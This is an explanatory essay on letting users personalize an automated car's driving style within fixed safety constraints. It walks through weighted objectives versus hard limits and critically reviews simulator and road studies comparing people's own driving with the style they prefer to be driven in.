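# Personalizing automated driving style while keeping safety constraints fixed

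## What driving style is and where it touches safety

Driving style is how a driver habitually chooses speed, following distance, acceleration, lane changes and gaps in traffic. Two people can drive the same road without incident, even though one follows closely and brakes late while the other hangs back and slows early. Software that steers and brakes also has a style, because it has to make the same kinds of choices on every trip. Carmakers increasingly let users adjust part of that style, through a button for following distance or a menu of modes from gentle to brisk. Several of the settings that change how a ride feels also change how much room the car has when something goes wrong.

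Research on driving style is much older than automated cars. *A review of research on driving styles and road safety* (Sagberg, Selpi and colleagues, 2015) traces it back to studies such as one from 1949, in which researchers interviewed taxi drivers and rode along with some of them. The drivers with many accidents were easily distracted, honked often and raced other cars away from the lights. Sagberg and colleagues define a style as a "habitual way of driving" that distinguishes one driver or group of drivers from others. They include both automatic habits and deliberate choices, but exclude behaviour that the road or the weather alone dictates. They add that researchers generally assume style affects crash risk but have not settled the details, including how best to measure a safe style.

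### The measurable parts

Speed is the most obvious part of driving style. Following distance is usually measured as a time gap, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by one's own speed. At 130 km/h, a 1-second gap is about 36 m and a 2-second gap about 72 m. (Some studies use "time headway", which is measured from other points on the car and gives slightly different figures.) Acceleration, in metres per second squared, includes speeding up, braking and the sideways push in a curve. Jerk, in metres per second cubed, is the rate at which acceleration changes, and passengers feel it as abruptness. A driver who eases onto the brake and one who stamps on it may reach the same braking force with very different jerk. Lane position is the car's distance from the centre of its lane. Gap acceptance is the shortest opening in traffic that a driver will pull into when merging or crossing.

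Zhu, Aoki and Shimazaki (2023) list speed, acceleration, jerk, speed difference and time gap among the measures researchers have used to assess driving style. Lane position matters more on country roads, where *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior* (2024) combined it with acceleration and jerk to describe how people take curves. The style that the study's drivers reported in a questionnaire was reflected in their driving, though mainly in acceleration and jerk.

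Most studies arrange styles on a scale from defensive to aggressive. For automated cars, Pan, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *From perceived typicality of in-vehicle stylistic cues to autonomous vehicle acceptance*, describe the aggressive end as higher speed, quicker acceleration and braking, and shorter following distances, and the defensive end as smoother control with larger margins. The scale is useful but crude. *Characterisation of motorway driving style using naturalistic driving data* found that two dimensions explained most of the variation among 76 motorway drivers, and interpreted them as a wish to save mental effort and a wish to get ahead. A single scale from defensive to aggressive would merge the two. Peng, Öztürk and colleagues (2026), in *How do older passengers of automated vehicles experience comfort on road?*, also warn that researchers configure "defensive" driving differently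 from study to study, so their results are not always comparable.

### Who is driving at Levels 2, 3 and 4

How much a user's preferences should count depends partly on what else the user has to do. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, provides the usual vocabulary, with levels from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation wherever a person could drive). Levels apply to the feature in use rather than the car, so one vehicle may offer a Level 2 feature on the motorway and a Level 4 feature in a car park.

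At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the human watches the road and steps in at once when the system misses something. The chart for the general public in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022) includes the line "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged", so someone who stops watching is still the driver and is being negligent.

At Level 3 the system does all the driving within set conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. The human may look away but must be ready to take over on request, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. At Level 4 nobody needs to be ready to take over. If the system fails, or the car is about to leave the conditions it was designed for, the system brings the car to a stable stop by itself. The human on board is a passenger, and the system may delay a passenger's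 request to switch it off.

SAE International intends these roles as technical descriptions of who performs which part of the driving. The country's law determines who pays or faces charges after a crash.

The user's role at each automation level affects what a style choice means for safety. A Level 2 driver who picks a shorter time gap has less time to catch the system's mistakes. At Level 3, a style the user chose in the first minute of the drive can stay in effect while they read. A Level 4 passenger only contributes a preference, so the system has to handle all of its consequences.

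### What comfort means

Engineers have mostly treated comfort as a matter of forces on the body. *Comfort in Automated Driving* (2024) reviewed 51 works and found that most dealt with the physical side. It lists 27 influences, from motion and cabin features to the passenger's understanding of the system. In *Conceptualising user comfort in automated driving*, Peng, Horn and colleagues (2024) asked nine experts which concepts were relevant. The experts had more words for discomfort than for comfort, but they did not think a comfortable ride was simply one without discomfort. They also wanted the car to communicate well and to have abilities that match what its users expect.

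In their 2026 interview study, Peng and colleagues use a broad definition of comfort as a "state involving subjective feelings of ease and pleasantness", which changes with expectations, traffic and surroundings. It has a physical layer (forces, vibration, noise, temperature, seating) and a psychological layer (trust, a feeling of safety, a sense that the car drives naturally). A ride can be comfortable in one respect but not the other. The researchers found psychological comfort alongside physical discomfort among the 27 people over 60 they interviewed after a ride through Delft in a van that seemed to drive itself but had a hidden human driver.

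Feeling safe is part of comfort, and it is easy to confuse with being safe. A passenger may relax at a following distance that leaves too little room to brake, or tense up during a manoeuvre that carries hardly any risk. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), one expert argued that anxious occupants may override the system or switch it off. This is an opinion rather than a measurement, but if it is right, a badly chosen style can reduce safety even when the car itself drives safely.

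### Comfort, safety and law

Some parts of driving style affect almost only comfort, and small differences in jerk are the clearest example. A car that brakes slightly more gently for a red light starts braking slightly earlier and stops at the same line. Even the effect on comfort seems modest. In *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*, de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023) used a moving simulator to give 23 people with closed eyes 136 short pushes each, forwards, backwards and sideways. The ratings depended mostly on acceleration. Forward pushes of up to 0.28 m/s² felt "excellent", the "so-so" band ended at 1.23 m/s², and anything above 2.12 m/s² felt "terrible". On this seven-step scale, each extra m/s² of acceleration worsened the rating by about 2.3 steps, while each extra m/s³ of jerk improved it by about 0.05. The improvement probably comes from the study's design,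 since the pushes with more jerk were also shorter, and de Winkel and colleagues do not rule out that stronger jerk makes a ride worse.

Settings of this kind are easy to personalize. *StyleDrive* (2025), a benchmark for automated driving, already adjusts its comfort limits to the style under test, tightening its acceleration and jerk thresholds by 20% for a "conservative" driver.

A comfort setting should govern ordinary driving but give way when a collision threatens. If it always limited jerk to 2 m/s³, the car would need four seconds to reach hard braking of perhaps 8 m/s², and at 130 km/h it would travel roughly 120 m in that time. *Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports more collisions under tighter comfort limits in simulation. The driving software was trained on recorded traffic scenes under limits it could not break. With limits at the extremes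 of human driving, 1.65% of the simulated vehicles collided, compared with 2.27% under the tighter limits of a normal comfortable ride. Without any limits the rate was 0.48%, but this was partly due to swerving and abrupt braking that no passenger would accept, so the comparison between the two limited versions is fairer.

The time gap to the car ahead affects both comfort and safety. If that car brakes and the car behind brakes just as hard but one second later, the distance between them shrinks by 36 m at 130 km/h. That is all of a 1-second gap and half of a 2-second gap. Safe-distance formulas can also account for cars that brake unequally. A system designed for comfort may change the gap a great deal while changing little else. In a traffic simulation, *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared software trained for comfort with software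 trained for speed. Their average speeds were nearly the same, at 4.4 and 4.5 m/s, but the comfortable version kept an average headway of 6.4 seconds, compared with 3.0 for the fast one. Comfort led to a larger safety margin in that simulation, but a user who finds long gaps irritating because other cars keep slipping into them would prefer a smaller one.

Speed in curves also affects both comfort and safety. The sideways acceleration is the square of the speed divided by the radius of the curve. In a bend of 100 m radius it is 1.0 m/s² at 36 km/h, 1.9 at 50 and 2.8 at 60, so driving 20% faster, from 50 to 60 km/h, increases it by 44%. The people in the simulator tolerated sideways motion least, and for them "so-so" ended at about 1 m/s² and "terrible" began at about 1.9. Someone who can see the bend coming would probably tolerate more. On a dry road, passengers become uncomfortable well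 before the tyres lose grip, so their preferences normally keep the car far from its physical limit. On ice that margin can disappear. Safe speed also depends on how far ahead the driver or the sensors can see, and passengers don't feel that limit as a force.

Gap acceptance belongs here as well, and so does lane position once the car nears the edge of its lane.

The law governs a further set of choices. Speed limits and stop signs bind everyone who uses the road, so neither the passenger nor the engineer has the right to set them aside to save a few seconds. This holds even for a brisk driver at an empty junction, where rolling through the stop sign may be smoother and do no harm. Speed is only partly a matter of style, because the law sets the maximum and fog or a bend may require a much lower speed. Below both limits, the choice is open to taste.

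### Weights and limits

The software that picks a car's next movement needs a rule for choosing among candidate plans. One option is a weighted objective, a single score that combines safety, speed and comfort, so that a gain in one can offset a loss in another. For example, a car behind a slow lorry might have two plans. Plan A is to stay there, with a risk of 1 and a delay of 10 on some agreed scale. Plan B is to pull out into a tight gap, with a risk of 3 and a delay of 4. The software multiplies each figure by its weight, adds the results and picks the plan with the lower total.

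| Plan | Risk | Delay | Score with weights 5 (risk) and 1 (delay) | Score with weights 5 (risk) and 2 (delay) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay behind the lorry | 1 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| B: pull out into a tight gap | 3 | 4 | 19 | 23 |

With the original weights, A has the lower total, 15 against B's 19, so the car chooses A. If a user in a hurry doubles the weight on delay, A's total rises to 25 and B's to 23, so the car chooses B. It now takes three times as much risk, even though the weight on risk has not changed.

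Capping the user's weight on delay does not solve this problem, because a cap limits how much risk the car will accept for each unit of time saved, but not how much risk it takes in total. B overtakes A once the weight passes 5/3, so a cap of 1.5 would keep A ahead of B in this example. In another situation, though, the car might have a plan with a risk of 3 and no delay. At that cap, this plan would score 15 and beat A, which scores 20.

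A safety constraint is a limit that the system must respect whatever the user has chosen. If the limit is a risk of no more than 2, the software discards B before it adds up any scores, and no choice of weights can bring B back. Rothenhäusler and colleagues draw the same contrast for software that learns by trial and error: a penalty with an adjustable weight makes violations rarer, but they are "never ruled out". (If every available plan breaks some limit, the system also needs an order of priority among its rules.)

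The user's preference still affects which plan is chosen within the limit. Suppose we add a plan C, which waits for a longer gap and has a risk of 2 and a delay of 7. With the original weights, C scores 17 and A is still the better plan. With the weight on delay doubled, C scores 24 and becomes the best plan within the limit. The hurried user gets a faster trip, and the risk rises from 1 to 2, the most the constraint allows.

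Optimising software tends to use all the room its limits allow. In simulations by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, the training did not reward a gentle ride, and under the looser comfort limits the software spent about 74% of its driving time accelerating or braking at levels between normal and the permitted extreme. Whoever sets a safety constraint should therefore expect some users' cars to drive at its limit for much of the trip, and should set it where that would be acceptable.

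## Experiments that replayed drivers' own driving to them

A car can drive in many styles within its safety constraints, and the obvious one to offer is the user's own. Engineers who teach cars from human demonstrations have generally assumed that people want a car that drives as aggressively or defensively as they do. Three research groups, one in the United States and two in Germany, tested this assumption in much the same way. They recorded people driving in a simulator and later took them along the same road as passengers in an automated car. One of the rides replayed the person's own driving.

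Replay lets researchers compare how a person drives with how they like to be driven in the same situations, such as behind the same slow car or at the same junction. But a recorded drive cannot respond to anything new, so the simulated traffic has to behave as it did the first time. The replay also reproduces the driver's mistakes along with their habits.

### A disguised replay for 15 students

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, recruited 15 students, twelve aged 18 to 24 and three aged 30 or 31. The students had an average of about five and a half years of driving experience. They used a stationary simulator with a projection screen, a gaming wheel and pedals. After some practice, each student drove a 9.6-mile track with 14 driving tasks, such as merging onto an expressway or turning at a light. The researchers asked them to drive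 as they would on real roads and to treat speed limits the way they usually did.

For a second session, the researchers combined six of the 14 tasks into four. The students rode through each in four styles: their own, another participant's, and an aggressive and a defensive preset that the researchers had created from demonstration drives. After each task, they rated every style on seven-point scales for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers treated the style rated highest for everyday use as the one a student preferred, and the style rated highest for similarity as the one the student perceived as their own. The students did not know that one of the styles was theirs, and the researchers avoided the phrase "driving style" throughout.

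In pilot sessions, a few people recognised their own drives from the simulator's quirks rather than from their manner of driving. One remembered stopping at a junction after pressing a stiff brake too early. The researchers therefore adjusted the brake and the steering. For the second session, they disguised the drives further by replacing the scenery and the surrounding cars and changing the order of the tasks, but they kept the route and the traffic situations. They also filtered the expressway stretches to smooth the car's sideways wobble, which reduced the variance of its position across the lane by 15% in the example they show. The filter did not change the distances to other cars.

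To compare styles, Basu and colleagues gave each drive a single defensiveness score, based on two to five measurements per task. On the expressway, these were distances and time gaps to other cars while following and changing lanes. At junctions, they included how early the driver began to brake, the speed at the junction and the highest speed in the turn. The researchers scaled each measurement relative to the group, reversing the sign for speeds, so that zero is roughly the average student and a higher score means more defensive driving. They averaged the measurements to get a score for each task, then averaged the four task scores to get a score for each person.

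An average like this can hide opposite deviations. If a student brakes for a junction one standard deviation earlier than the average student but takes the turn one standard deviation faster, the +1 and −1 cancel and the student looks typical. The score also mixes distance to other cars, which directly affects safety, with turning speed, which mostly affects comfort at moderate speeds on a dry road.

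### What the students preferred

On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own (paired t-test, t = −2.58, p = .0121). If people had no preference either way, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 80 experiments.

Basu and colleagues also report that nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own on at least one of the four tasks. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a student who picked at random among four rides on each task would have a 255 in 256 chance of doing the same, ignoring ties. The other six students put their own style first, or tied for first, on all four tasks without knowing it was theirs. The students' own styles were therefore fairly popular, and the case that they preferred a more defensive style rests on the scores.

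The scores varied by task, and so did the presets on offer.

| Task | Aggressive preset's score | Defensive preset's score | Preferred style compared with own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: car ahead slows, change lanes and merge back | −0.77 | −0.22 | More aggressive, not significant |
| 2: change lanes with a fast car approaching, merge back into steady traffic | −0.89 | 1.33 | More defensive, significant |
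| 3: stop at a red light, then turn left on green | −1.82 | 0.77 | More defensive, significant |
| 4: turn right on green without stopping | −1.49 | 0.72 | No significant difference |

Task 1 showed the opposite pattern from tasks 2 and 3, and the presets explain much of the difference. Both presets scored below zero, so even the "defensive" car drove a little more aggressively than the average student. Several students who had left more room than that car still preferred it. One of them complained about a replay of their own driving: "In this one I felt like we gave a lot of room". Students this cautious who wanted a different style had to choose a more aggressive one, unless the other participant's drive happened to be gentler.

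The task had a significant effect on the difference between preferred and own style (p = .0101), and Basu and colleagues conclude that preferences depend on the situation. They may well be right, but the two presets were only 0.55 apart in Task 1 and between 2.2 and 2.6 apart in the others, so the experiment cannot separate a change in preference from a change in the options offered.

Random choice from the menu would not explain the overall preference for defensive driving. If we score both the student's own style and the other participant's as zero, the four rides average −0.25 in Task 1, 0.11 in Task 2, −0.26 in Task 3 and −0.19 in Task 4. Students choosing at random would therefore have ended up slightly more aggressive overall than their own driving, whereas the real students chose more defensive rides. The menu does make it hard to tell how much more defensive they wanted the ride to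 be. In Task 2, a student who wanted a slightly longer gap had to accept a preset far out at 1.33, hope that the other participant's drive happened to suit, or stay with their own style.

### Mistaking one's own style

The students mostly liked the driving style they thought was closest to their own. On each task, 80 to 93% of them gave that style a top rating for everyday use. The defensiveness scores of the style they thought was closest to their own and the style they preferred were strongly correlated (.86).

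Depending on the task, 46 to 67% of participants failed to identify their own driving style, and the correlation between the style they thought was theirs and their actual style was only .40. Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car that drives as they *think* they drive.

The paper's phrase for the .40, "little correlation", somewhat understates the relationship. Guessing among four rides would be wrong 75% of the time, and the students did better than that, so they had some idea of their own style. But actual style accounts for only about 16% of the variation in perceived style, while perceived style accounts for 74% of the variation in preferred style. In Tasks 2 and 3, several students thought they drove more defensively than they did, and in Task 1 several thought they drove slightly more aggressively.

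The .86 correlation doesn't show which judgement came first. The students may have had a picture of their own driving and wanted the car to match it. Or they may have enjoyed a ride and then decided that it resembled their own driving, as people who think they drive well might do. The second explanation is a serious possibility because the same interview asked for both ratings.

Recognising a replay is also harder than knowing how one drives. The researchers had removed the familiar scenery and smoothed the steering, and the students were watching from the driver's seat with nothing to do. People seem better at judging how aggressively they drive. In *MAVERIC* (2023), which used a learned imitation of each participant's driving instead of a recording, participants rated the imitation about as aggressive as their own driving. A person may know how defensive or aggressive their driving is and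 still fail to pick their own lane change out of four.

Even so, the mismatch matters for any car with a setting such as "drive like me". A user who chooses it may think they keep longer gaps than they really do. If the software copies their recorded driving accurately, that user gets a smaller safety margin than they expected.

### How much weight 15 students can bear

The p-value is probably too low. The test treated about 60 pairs of scores from only 15 students as separate observations. One person's answers tend to resemble each other, so four answers from one student carry less information than one answer from each of four students. A standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With four answers per student, even a ρ of 0.2 reduces t from 2.58 to 2.04, below the 2.14 or so needed for significance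 at the 5% level with 15 people. The tasks differed so much that ρ may have been close to zero, in which case the result stands. Averaging each student's differences and testing those 15 averages would have avoided the problem.

The lack of motion could have distorted the result in either direction. Passengers who cannot feel braking or cornering may tolerate a more aggressive ride than they would on the road, so with motion they might have preferred the defensive preset even more strongly. But the students also could not feel their own braking in the first session, so they may have driven more roughly than they do in real life. In that case, preferring a gentler style than the recorded one might only mean preferring how they normally drive. Most rated the simulator as somewhat similar to their daily driving, though one gave it −2 on a scale from −3 to +3 and complained about the missing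 motion.

The participants were also young. If students drive more briskly than most people, they may be more likely to prefer a style gentler than their own, and older drivers might respond quite differently.

### Overtaking on a German motorway

Griesche, Nicolay and colleagues (2016) found in *Should my car drive as I do?* that most drivers in a moving simulator at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) preferred their own driving style or a similar one. The experiment covered only overtaking on a motorway with two lanes in each direction. Käthner and Griesche (2017) report in the slides for their talk, *Should My Vehicle Drive As I Do?*, that 41 people, 34 of them men, drove in the first session and 35 returned about three months later. They explain in the talk's abstract that the drivers were told to travel at 120 km/h and so had to overtake slower cars.

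Each driver overtook 25 times in each of three situations. In the first, the left lane was free. In the second, a car was approaching from behind in that lane at 140 km/h, and in the third, at 160 km/h. When the driver is going 120 km/h, the faster car gains about 11 m every second and the slower one less than 6 m, so timing matters more in the third situation.

Software then compared the recorded overtaking manoeuvres by how the car's lane position, speed and sideways acceleration varied with its distance from the car ahead. If a driver overtook in one way 70% of the time and in another way 30%, the researchers used the more frequent way to represent that driver. For each situation, the software also sorted the drivers into four groups with similar styles. When the other car was travelling at 140 km/h, the groups had 10, 11, 6 and 14 members.

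In the second session the automated system drove at Level 2, so the people in the simulator nominally still had to supervise. They watched clips of about 40 seconds, each showing one of the four group styles or their own. The clips came in blocks of three, and after each block they named the best and the worst. A style's score is the number of times a person called it best, minus the number of times they called it worst, divided by the number of times they saw it. It runs from −1 (always worst) to +1 (always best).

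On average, the drivers rated their own style positively in all three situations, but their ratings varied, and some preferred a style opposite to their own. In each situation, the group style with more sideways acceleration and less distance to other cars did significantly worse than the others. Even people who drove that way themselves disliked it. They wanted larger gaps and gentler movement when the car was driving, which is the pattern Basu and colleagues found among their students.

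For each situation, Käthner and Griesche then compared the group style with the highest average score against a personal style, which a formula predicted from each person's manual driving. The formula could predict preferences that differed from that driving, for instance that people who leave short gaps want longer ones. With the left lane free, the group style scored 0.41 and the personal one 0.48. With a car approaching at 140 km/h the scores were 0.23 and 0.40, and at 160 km/h they were 0.23 and 0.48. Personalization therefore added little when the left lane was free and a lot in demanding traffic. If the formula was tuned on the same 35 people, new drivers would probably benefit less.

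### Older drivers who preferred a faster ride

Hartwich, Pech and colleagues considered drivers' age in *Abschlussbericht „DriveMe“*, the final report of a project at Chemnitz University of Technology. They tested 20 people aged 25 to 45 and 20 aged over 65 in a simulator without motion. Each participant drove a route with 11 situations on a rural road and a motorway, including a red light, a lorry half blocking the lane and a motorway entry. They then watched a replay of their drive. About six weeks later, they took three more automated rides in random order: their own drive again and two by other participants.

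During each ride, participants held a control and pressed its button harder the less comfortable they felt, which gave a continuous record of discomfort from 0 to 100. After each ride, they filled in a questionnaire on comfort and enjoyment.

Averaged over everyone, participants' own driving style did not differ significantly in comfort from the others (p = .845). Younger people tended to find their own style more comfortable, while older people tended to prefer other people's, and this difference between the age groups was significant for both comfort (p = .012) and enjoyment (p = .001). The running record of discomfort showed the same pattern, but the difference was not significant (p = .153).

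To see whether speed explained the pattern, the researchers measured how much faster or slower each ride was than the person's own drive. Among the older people, faster rides were more enjoyable (a correlation of .38) but no more comfortable (−.01), so their preference for a faster car was mainly about enjoyment. Hartwich and colleagues' explanation is that many older people drive slowly and brake early to make up for slower perception and reactions, and no longer need to when a machine is driving. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test whether those abilities were related to the drivers' preferences.

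Another explanation is how the researchers chose the drives. They discarded 24 of the 40 recordings because of accidents, missed exits or other behaviour implausible for an automated car, and drew other people's drives from the remaining 16. They screened only other people's drives, so some participants may have compared their own flawed drive with a stranger's screened one. If the older group made more of the mistakes, this alone would have made their own style look worse.

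Some discomfort had little to do with driving style. When the car drove in younger participants' own style, their discomfort almost disappeared at the red light and the motorway exit, but it remained at a crossing with waiting traffic and at the motorway entry. In interviews, participants said they did not know whether the car had noticed the other vehicles. Hartwich and colleagues suggest showing passengers what the car has detected, which would leave its gaps and speeds unchanged.

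Twenty younger drivers, 18 of them from the simulator study, later tried three speed profiles in a real car on a closed track: a copy of their own, a fast one and a slow one. The car accelerated to 30 km/h, held that speed and braked to a stop. The drivers enjoyed the fast profile more than the slow one and found its braking slightly more pleasant than that of their own profile (p = .043). They disliked the slow profile's braking, but it slowed the car in steps as well as early, so they may have objected to the steps rather than to the caution. Everyone also experienced their own profile first, so the order may have affected the results.

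### Why the answers differ

| Study | People who compared styles | Source of "own style" | Alternatives | Driving | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | 15 students | One drive, disguised | Two presets and one other participant's drive | Lane changes and junctions | More defensive than own |
| Griesche and colleagues | 35 drivers | A typical manoeuvre out of 25 | Four common styles per situation | Overtaking at 120 km/h | Mostly own or similar |
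| Hartwich and colleagues | 20 younger and 20 older drivers | One drive | Two other participants' drives | A mixed route | Younger: own. Older: other people's, often faster |

Participants could only choose among the driving styles each study offered. At DLR, the four common styles came from the participants' own driving, so nearly everyone had one close to their own, and choosing it counted as preferring a similar style. In the American study, a student who wanted something between their own driving and the defensive preset usually had no such option. The older participants in Chemnitz saw drives from a pool that included younger drivers, and someone who already drives slowly has few slower drives to choose from.

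The studies also differed in how well the "own style" they replayed represented a driver's usual driving. A single drive can include untypical moments, such as a late brake or a hesitant merge. Someone whose one recorded drive was very aggressive or very timid probably drives a little more moderately on most days. They would then seem to prefer a more moderate style than the recorded one, even if they only wanted their normal driving. DLR reduced this problem by using the most typical of 25 manoeuvres, which may be one reason why own style did so well there.

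Different manoeuvres bring out different parts of a driving style. Everyone in the DLR experiment was told to drive at 120 km/h, so it could show little about preferred speed but a great deal about when drivers preferred to pull out. On the mixed route in Chemnitz, speed was what distinguished cautious drivers from brisk ones. Supervision may also have mattered. People who have to watch a Level 2 system might value a familiar style because it makes the system's next move easier to anticipate, but none of the three groups compared supervisors with passengers.

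The young students and the older people in Chemnitz moved in opposite directions, but both may have moved towards the middle. Hartwich and colleagues' participants said they wanted a brisk but not jerky ride, with good anticipation. Hartwich and colleagues similarly think a single style that suits most people is more promising than a copy of each person's driving, though they would still let users choose among a few variants. DLR's results support part of this, since the great majority liked certain styles, but the gains from personalization in heavier traffic suggest that one style would leave many people less satisfied than they could be.

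These preferences may also change as people get used to automation. In *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023) asked 103 people to state speeds for written descriptions of Level 3 drives. They generally wanted the car to go slightly slower than they would drive themselves, but those with the most trust in automated cars wanted nearly the same speed. In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, a small DLR study by Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), people who set the style themselves also ended up with slower driving and longer gaps than their own. A first ride in a simulator may therefore overstate how much caution the same person will want after a year of daily use.

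## Asking people to show, set or state the style they want

In the replay experiments, people could only choose among rides that researchers had prepared. Other researchers let participants specify the style themselves by driving the way they would like to be driven, adjusting an automated car while it drove them, or naming a speed for a situation on paper. People who demonstrated the style they wanted drove almost exactly as they normally did. People who adjusted the car ended up with one more cautious than themselves, and people who answered on paper wanted it to drive about 3 km/h slower than themselves.

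The disagreement matters to carmakers because they could sell a product similar to each method, with software that copies its owner's driving, offers a menu of settings, or asks a few questions at the start. Researchers still know little about how drivers work out which style they prefer and communicate it to a car (*Identifying Preferred Driving Styles of Automated Vehicles Through Drivers' Feedback*, 2025).

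### Demonstrating a style on the motorway

Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023), in *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics*, analysed the driving of 42 Mercedes-Benz employees, none of whom worked on driver assistance. Each drove a Mercedes S-Class along a motorway near Stuttgart. On the outward leg, the researchers did not tell participants how to drive or mention the measuring equipment in the boot. For the return leg, they asked each participant to drive the way they would want a Level 3 car to.

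The researchers gave each leg a style score from 0 (very defensive) to 1 (very aggressive). The score is the average of four measures: top speed where there was no speed limit, median time gap, the share of time spent less than one second behind another car, and the share of time above the speed limit. They invented two extreme drivers to anchor the scale.

| Measure | Invented defensive driver | Invented aggressive driver |
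|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 115 km/h | 180 km/h |
| Median time gap | 2.5 s | 1.0 s |
| Time with a gap under 1 s | 5% | 40% |
| Time above the speed limit | 0% | 80% |

Suppose someone reaches 150 km/h, keeps a median gap of 1.6 seconds, spends 15% of the time at a gap of less than one second and speeds 20% of the time. If the invented drivers marked the exact ends of the scale, the four measures would be 0.54, 0.60, 0.29 and 0.25, and the score would be 0.42. The real scale is slightly wider because some participants went beyond the invented drivers.

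The 42 participants scored 0.38 on average when driving normally and 0.36 when demonstrating the style they wanted (p = .272). A study of this size may have missed a small difference, but a large one is unlikely. The figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.02 to 0.06 for the shift towards defensive driving, compared with a standard deviation of 0.16 in the participants' own styles.

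The score covers only speed and following distance, though, so someone who demonstrated gentler braking or smoother lane changes would have received the same score as before. Everyone also gave the demonstration on the return leg, where traffic and speed limits may have been different. If those differences led people to drive faster, they could have hidden a modest attempt to drive more defensively.

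### Riding in a calmer car

The same people then rode the whole route in the passenger seat of another S-Class. No Level 3 system had approval for speeds above 60 km/h at the time, so Vasile and colleagues presented the car's Level 2 functions as Level 3. A safety driver sat with his hands near the wheel. He initiated the lane changes and took over the steering when the system reached its limits or when the researchers wanted to vary a manoeuvre. The system drove without his intervention 76% of the time.

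Vasile and colleagues told participants to judge the driving regardless of who was responsible for it. This works for comfort, since a passenger feels the same braking whether a person or a computer is driving. It works less well for safety, as they acknowledge, because sitting beside a trained driver is more reassuring than sitting beside an empty seat.

The car obeyed every speed limit, never went faster than 130 km/h and kept to a time-gap setting between one and two seconds. Its average style score was 0.18, so it drove more defensively than most of its passengers. The passengers rated 2,544 situations for comfort and safety, from −3 to +3. The 23 people whose own scores were within 0.16 of the car's gave it an average comfort rating of 2.26. The other 19, who all drove more aggressively than the car, gave it 1.83. The correlation between safety ratings and the difference in style was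 0.00, so the more aggressive drivers seem to have found the car less comfortable but no less safe.

These results are weak evidence that people are most comfortable in a car that drives like them. The correlation between comfort and the difference in style was only 0.09. Everyone with a close match was a fairly calm driver, and calm drivers may simply enjoy calm cars or give higher ratings in general. Nobody rode in a car that drove more aggressively than they did.

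After the ride, 26 of the 42 participants chose the car's style as one they would want from a Level 3 system (they could choose several). The style participants had demonstrated earlier scored twice as high on average as the car's, so at least some of them accepted a much calmer style than the one they had demonstrated.

The 26 differed from the other 16 partly in how they judged the car's decisions. They gave its choice of lane an average comfort rating of 0.21, compared with −1.21 from the others. When the car overtook on the right, they rated its safety at 2.60, while the others rated it at 0.45. The car only did this where German law allows it, but most participants did not know the rule correctly. An explanation on the screen might have fixed that problem, but a longer gap or a lower speed would not have.

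### Adjusting the car from inside

Shah and colleagues had 14 people drive a motorway route in DLR's moving simulator and then ride along it in an automated car. During the ride, a touchscreen let them change how the car accelerated, followed, overtook and changed lanes, and the car responded at once. With the settings they chose, it drove more slowly and smoothly than they had, stayed closer to the centre of the lane and left larger gaps. The researchers report the direction of these differences but no significance tests.

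Some of the shift must have come from the controller, the software that steers the car and sets its speed. Lane position is the clearest case, because the researchers do not list it among the adjustable settings, and a computer holds a lane more steadily than a person using a simulator's steering wheel. Jerk is ambiguous. Participants could ask for gentler acceleration, but even at its liveliest setting the software would probably accelerate more smoothly than a person. Following distance is better evidence of a preference because people could change it directly, though the result still depends on the range offered and the starting setting.

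The order of the drives adds to the uncertainty. Everyone drove manually first, so that they would know the road before they used the automation. Their recorded "own style" therefore includes their first minutes with unfamiliar pedals and steering, which would make almost anyone's driving jerkier. The instructions also differed: participants were to drive as they normally would in the manual drive, but were encouraged to look for automation settings that felt comfortable and acceptable. A second manual drive at the end would have shown how much of the difference was due to practice, and a ride on fixed settings would have shown how the controller drives when nobody adjusts it.

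Shah and colleagues go further and suggest that people often preferred the inverse of their own driving. They base this on cosine similarity, which was negative for most participants. It is positive when two sets of measurements deviate from the average in the same direction and negative when they deviate in opposite directions. But it can be negative without any inversion. Suppose one person drives with a gap of 1.2 seconds and sets the car to 1.8, while another drives with 1.4 and sets it to 2.0. The average of all four gaps is 1.6, so both people are below it when driving and above it when riding. Each person's similarity is therefore negative, even though the one who kept the longer gap also chose the longer gap for the car. Measuring deviations from separate averages for manual and automated drives would avoid this, but the researchers do not specify which method they used.

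An earlier DLR experiment gives a better idea of what people do with such settings, because it compares their final choices with the starting values. In *Personalized user profiles for autonomous vehicles* (2019), Trende, Gräfing and Weber proposed letting users customise a car's style manoeuvre by manoeuvre. For the experiment, reported in *Investigation of Graphical User Interfaces for Online Driving Style Customization* (2023), Trende, Krefting and colleagues derived three presets from the driving of 25 people and tested them on 11 others. All 11 started with the middle preset, "Relaxed". They rode twice on simulated rural roads, first with a simple screen and then with a more detailed one.

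| Setting | Defensive | Relaxed | Sport | Average final choice, detailed screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time headway when following | 2.0 s | 1.6 s | 1.0 s | 1.6 s |
| Sideways acceleration (software parameter) | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Time headway at the start of overtaking | 3.5 s | 2.8 s | 2.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Distance ahead of the overtaken car before moving back | 30 m | 20 m | 10 m | 15 m |

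On average, participants wanted the car to pull out almost as early as the defensive preset, but move sideways as briskly as the sporty one and cut back in sooner than the relaxed one. Trende and colleagues interpret the increases as a wish for more safety. That fits the earlier start, but higher sideways acceleration is a change towards the sporty end. Participants could not have set this combination with a single slider from defensive to aggressive.

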